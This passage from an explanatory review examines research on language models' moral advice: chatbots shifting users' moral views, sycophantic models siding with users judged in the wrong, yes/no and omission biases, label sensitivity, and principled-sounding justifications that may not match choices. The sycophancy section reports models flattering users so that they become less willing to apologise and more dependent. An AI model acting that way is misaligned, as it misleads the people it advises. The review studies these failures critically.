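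Right after the discussions, the group with the rule-based chatbot had higher deontological scores than the other group (d = 0.90), and the group with the outcome-based chatbot had higher utilitarian scores (d = 0.98). Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, about 40% and 25% smaller, though Lyu and colleagues call this decay slight. The remaining differences were still medium-sized, and because assignment was random, they are good evidence of a lasting effect.

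A second experiment, with 274 people in the United States, added a group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Relative to this group, the rule-based chatbot raised deontological scores (d = 0.77) and the outcome-based one raised utilitarian scores (d = 0.67).

It is less certain that people's moral principles changed. At the follow-up, participants judged the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed, so they may have remembered the conclusions. In the second experiment, Lyu and colleagues also asked about policies the chatbots had not mentioned, such as compulsory vaccination. People with higher deontological scores after talking to the rule-based chatbot were less willing to vote for these policies. But something else about those people could explain part of this statistical link.

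Neither experiment compared the chatbot with a person who made the same arguments. Earlier work found that the effect of other people's opinions fades within about three days, and Teng and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's influence may last longer. But this compares a five-minute conversation with much briefer exposure to other people's ratings, so it is weak evidence about chatbots themselves.

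### Judging one's own conflict

People who rate answers to trolley dilemmas or letters to a newspaper are judging a stranger's problem, so they lose nothing if the answer condemns the act. Someone who asks about their own quarrel may have to apologise if the answer goes against them, and the adviser knows only their side.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, respond in this situation. Sycophancy here means agreeing with users excessively or flattering them. The researchers used another language model to count how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human answers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 points higher. Across all three sets of questions,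 the researchers put the difference at 49%.

One of those sets consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. A model that answered at random would do so about half the time, so the comparison on general requests is better evidence that the models lean towards the user.

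Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects of such replies. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of four Reddit conflicts and read one reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on 1-to-7 scales, with affirming replies than with critical ones.

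| Conflict | People | Felt "in the right" | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, with a warm or neutral style of reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined, with a human or AI source label | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Their own | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The affirming replies made people less willing to apologise, but people rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the affirming chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In the imagined conflicts, the Reddit community had judged the person to be in the wrong, which gives some reason to think the affirming replies were worse advice. Nobody else judged people's own conflicts, so some of those people may have been in the right.

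Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral reply, because participants tended to read neutral replies as affirming. The experiments therefore can't show whether affirmation made people more sure of themselves or criticism made them less so.

The source label again affected ratings without affecting judgments. Participants rated the same reply about 0.6 points higher for quality and 1.1 points higher for moral trust when they thought a person had written it. The label did not significantly affect how right they felt or how willing they were to reconcile, and affirming replies had about the same effect under both labels.

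The effects were smallest in people's own conflicts, perhaps because people already have firm opinions about quarrels they have lived through. But the experiments also differed in other ways. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier preprint with the same title that they asked participants to recall ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, while the imagined conflicts had a clear verdict against the user. None of the experiments asked outsiders to rate the same replies, so the difference between judging one's own case and judging another's has to be inferred from separate studies.

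Readers with no stake in a dilemma may prefer a model's answer because of its reasons, its style or a verdict they share. When people prefer a reply that takes their side in their own quarrel, another obvious explanation is that they want to be in the right. High blind ratings for advice to strangers are therefore weak evidence that people will get, or want, equally good advice about themselves.

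People may not recognise this. Participants often described the affirming chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment with source labels, affirmation had a larger effect on those who thought the adviser was objective, although some may have judged it objective because it had agreed with them.

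## Comparing models' verdicts with people's own verdicts

Researchers can also put the same moral questions to people and to models, without having anyone rate the answers. Comparing the answers shows whether models reach the same verdicts as people, but not whether people like what the models write.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the earlier example, 70% of people refuse to push the man off the footbridge. A model that always refuses agrees with 70% of raters, while one that refuses 70% of the time agrees with only 58% on average. But the first model's refusal rate is 30 percentage points higher than people's, while the second model's is the same as theirs.

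People may also approve of advice they wouldn't follow. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the greater good. Landes and colleagues' participants rated altruistic advice far higher than selfish advice. People could therefore rate a model highly for giving more altruistic answers than their own.

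### Everyday dilemmas and human disagreement

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared ten models with users of a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Their dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma. Each judgment is a verdict on the person's behaviour, with reasons.

Models might have seen the original posts in training, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them. They kept only the 7% of rewritten posts that the same model did not recognise as forum posts in any of three checks. Each model then judged every dilemma as many times as people had.

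The researchers measured the gap between the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable and the share of a model's answers that rated it acceptable. If the shares are 70% for people and 95% for the model, for example, the gap is 25 percentage points. The best single models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini, had an average gap of 25 points. Claude models averaged 28 points, and pooling the answers from all the models gave an average of 22.

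The gap between models and people depended on human consensus, the share of people who gave the majority verdict. Models were close to people when at least 90% of people agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, the gap was about 34 points for OpenAI's models and 30 for the pool.

A gap of 34 points on an evenly divided dilemma means that the model's answers split about 84 to 16. Some of this gap is due to chance, because with 32 human and 32 model answers per dilemma, it would average about 10 points even if both sets of answers came from the same mix of views. If a model always gives the majority's verdict, its gap equals the size of the minority, so it will be 5 points when 95% of people agree and 50 points when they are evenly split. The rest of the gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models reason worse about divisive questions.

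If 1,000 people asked about such a dilemma, about 840 would get the same advice. You can't detect this one-sidedness from ratings of single verdicts, because when raters are evenly split, half of them will agree with either verdict.

Researchers should therefore record how much people agree about each scenario, as well as whether it is personal or impersonal. If one of Greene's categories contains more divisive dilemmas than another, that could explain a difference in results between them.

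Russo and colleagues also compared the values that people and models mentioned in their reasons. A language model extracted 3,783 expressions, which the researchers and human annotators reduced to 60 values. People and models shared nine of their ten most common values, but models relied on their top ten much more heavily.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mentions that were of autonomy | 5.5% | 22.3% |
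| Share of mentions in the top ten values | 35.2% | 81.6% |
| Average diversity of values within a dilemma (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.46 |

The difference between models and people within individual dilemmas is smaller than the top-ten figures suggest. Models seem to use similar values from one dilemma to the next, while people use different ones, such as inclusivity or the welfare of children.

The researchers then gave models samples of the values that people tend to mention on each topic, which cut the average gap in verdicts from 22 points to 8. They also combined several of these samples into one answer and asked 100 people to compare it with a standard answer. Participants noticed that the combined answer covered more perspectives, but they preferred it in only 51.6% of comparisons. Apparently, an answer can omit considerations that matter to many people and lose very little approval.

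### How rewording can reverse the advice

Cheung and colleagues found that models answering moral dilemmas had a stronger preference for doing nothing (omission bias) than people did. Most models also leaned towards answering "no", whichever choice "no" stood for.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the second bias with someone who is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. A typical model answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping. The table gives an invented figure of 70% for the share of raters who think the person should help.

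| Question | Model's answer | Resulting advice | Raters who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you leave the call to help? | No | Stay on the call | 30% |
| Do you stay on the call rather than help? | No | Go and help | 70% |

If human writers held the same views as the raters, raters would agree with 58% of the writers' verdicts under either wording. The model would score 28 points below people in a study that used only the first question, and 12 points above them in a study that used only the second. No rater in either study would see the contradiction, because each would read only one answer, perhaps with sensible reasons about duties to colleagues or to friends.

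Answering "no" to both questions can be consistent if "no" means that neither choice is required. But people's own answers to such pairs did not show this pattern, so most readers probably would not understand the advice that way.

The first of the four studies compared 285 people from a representative US sample with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 (Dolan, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, 2025). The next two studies, with 474 and 491 people, confirmed the omission bias and found the lean towards "no", including in everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

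This lean towards "no" could also affect the results for Greene's scenarios. Garcia and colleagues asked whether an act was appropriate, so "no" always meant rejecting it. The lean might have helped davinci-003 match raters who rejected personal harms, but it wouldn't explain why the model, like people, approved of impersonal acts more often. Also, Cheung and colleagues did not test GPT-3.5.

In the fourth study, the researchers compared versions of Llama 3.1 to look for the source of the biases. The version fine-tuned (trained further) as a chatbot showed both biases, but the version without this training did not. Neither did a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, so fine-tuning doesn't always produce them.

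Developers often fine-tune chatbots using people's ratings of their answers. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that these ratings are not enough to detect such biases. The evidence about where the biases come from is limited to one family of models, but raters who see one answer at a time would plausibly miss a bias that appears only when two answers are compared.

### Inaction, option labels and newer models

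In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models for omission bias by changing what happens if nobody intervenes. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer, which is badly injured and suffering. In the first version, a friend will kill it humanely only if the driver asks. In the second, the friend is about to kill it and the driver can stop them. Someone who answers "no" to intervening in both versions leaves the deer to suffer in the first and lets it die in the second.

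The models had to answer yes or no to 218 such pairs. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | under 1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% |

The bias varied widely, and two of these models chose to intervene in both versions slightly more often than they chose inaction in both. The rates would be lower for a typical set of dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which a model gave conflicting answers when told to follow different moral theories. Across the eight models in their main test, the average rate of "no" to both was 30% for these scenarios and about 12% for those they left out. The study had no human participants, so the results can't show whether the newer models have a stronger bias than people.

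Answering "no" also meant choosing inaction in every question, so the test can't separate omission bias from a bias towards the word "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tended to answer "no" whether it signalled agreement or disagreement. The bias towards "no" may therefore have little to do with morality.

Even the labels on the options can change the results. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated an earlier study of whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. They reproduced its results for Llama 2, a small model from 2023, using 50,000 scenarios, then changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The model chose (B) in almost every valid answer, and its apparent preferences on matters such as age and social status almost entirely reversed.

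A preference for a label can look like a moral preference when the scenarios are unbalanced. Suppose a model always picks the second option, and the second option happens to spare the younger group in 60% of scenarios. The model will seem to favour the young even though age played no part in its choices. Oh and Demberg found such an imbalance in the original scenarios. After they corrected it, some models no longer showed significant preferences on several moral dimensions. The models were more reliable when the scenario posed no real dilemma, which fits the finding that models match people best where people agree.

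Giving people and models identical questions does not solve this problem. Barabadi and colleagues used the same wording, options and rating scales for both, but acknowledge that the order and labels of the options may affect models' answers. They also had to press models that refused to choose, so some of the recorded verdicts came only after a refusal.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten newer models on 20 dilemmas, using many versions of each question to separate the effect of the answer word from the effects of its position and the verdict it expressed. With its reasoning mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed the option with the better overall consequences about 91 percentage points less often when "yes" meant endorsing it than when "no" did. This figure is less certain than the others because some of the model's answers were unusable. Claude Opus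 5 showed only small effects when set to reason as much as possible.

GPT-5.6 Luna's answers hardly changed when "approve" became "oppose". But with neutral labels such as A and B, and with reasoning turned off, its answers leaned towards the approving verdict by 42 points. When Huang reworded the whole question instead of changing one verb, this lean shrank to between 7 and 13 points and was no longer clearly different from zero. The newer models therefore don't share a single bias, and the size of an effect can depend on how researchers test for it.

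The results were more stable when models described their decision in their own words. Models clearly chose one option in about 97.5% of these responses, and their choices agreed closely with their numerical ratings of the same options (median correlation of 0.87). The answer format may therefore partly explain any poor match between people's and models' yes-or-no answers, and raters who read free text may be seeing a more settled judgment.

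But this test presented both options to the models. A person who asks a chatbot "Should I leave the call?" mentions only one, so the stability may not carry over to ordinary requests for advice.

### The same verdict with different reasons

Models and people can also reach similar verdicts while understanding a situation differently. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing. In different versions, the doctor stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two samples of people (125 and 742) and five models rated the doctor's moral character and possible motives from 1 to 6.

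The table shows how much each rating rose or fell when the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent. The human figures come from the smaller sample.

| Rating | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
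| Wish to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People and models both rated a doctor more favorably for reporting the fraud. But people did not think reporting showed a greater wish to help others, and they were more likely to suspect hostility. Every model rated the whistleblower as more helpful, and none raised its hostility rating as much as people did.

In the comparison with the smaller sample, the correlation between people's and models' average character ratings was between 0.90 and 0.95, but these figures are based on only four versions of the story. Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.92 even though it rated a doctor who went to the press no higher than one who stayed silent. The study also covers only one situation, and the models often gave the highest possible scores, which makes their patterns harder to compare with people's.

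A rater could agree that the doctor was right to report the fraud without noticing this difference. It would matter more if a doctor asked a chatbot how colleagues were likely to react, because an answer based on the models' judgments of whistleblowers might not mention that colleagues could suspect the doctor of spite.

A justification may also be a poor guide to the choice it accompanies. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. Language models then sorted the responses into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Reasoning at the lowest stage is about avoiding punishment, while reasoning at the highest two is based on abstract principles such as universal rights. The highest two stages accounted for 86% of the models' responses, compared with about 20% for people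 in general.

Most models made choices that broadly matched the reasons they gave. But some, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, tended to give high-stage reasons for choices that seemed to belong to a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues conclude that training may have taught models to use the language of mature moral reasoning without teaching them to reason that way.

The evidence for a mismatch is weaker than the evidence about language. Kohlberg's stages describe how people justify a choice, and someone at any stage can argue for or against the same act, so it is unclear what makes a choice "low-stage". No human coders checked the scores, and the models that assigned them may have scored principled language too highly. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that chatbot training rewards much the same language that characterizes Kohlberg's highest stages.

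A model's appeal to human dignity doesn't prove that concern for dignity produced its verdict. Raters can notice when a justification supports the opposite choice, and they can record this if they are asked about the verdict and the justification separately. But they can't tell from one response whether the model would have used the same principle to defend whichever verdict it reached.

### What raters' approval can establish

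One could reply that raters' approval is some of the best evidence available, because most moral dilemmas have no agreed answer. Raters can notice when an answer ignores an important consideration or recommends something cruel. Apart from its value as evidence, approval matters when a group has to live with a decision, because a rule that most members find unreasonable will be hard to sustain.

Matching people's verdicts is not a better test of quality. If people are evenly divided on a dilemma, a chatbot could match that split by flipping a coin for each user, which would be a bad way to give advice. People also have biases, including a preference for inaction, so a model might differ from them because its judgments are better.

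If two texts reach the same verdict and raters don't know who wrote them, a preference for the model's text is good evidence that those raters find its reasons or wording better. It is weaker evidence that the advice is good, because raters may not know whether the facts are right and can't see what the model would have written if the question had been worded differently. One group's approval is also weak evidence of what people with other values would think, especially where opinion is divided.

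Researchers can check whether a model's advice is consistent even when nobody knows the right answer. If the model advises the person on the call to stay under one wording and to go under another, and the choice matters, at least one of those answers is bad advice. A rating study could check this by showing each rater one answer and then the model's answer to the reworded question. Suppose 80% of raters approve of the first answer, but only 30% still trust the advice after seeing both. The 80% would measure how convincing the answer was by itself, and the 30% would better indicate whether readers think the model's advice is reliable.

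Neither figure would show whether taking the advice leaves people better off. To find out, researchers would have to follow people with real dilemmas after they had acted on the advice, and compare them with people who had received other advice or none.
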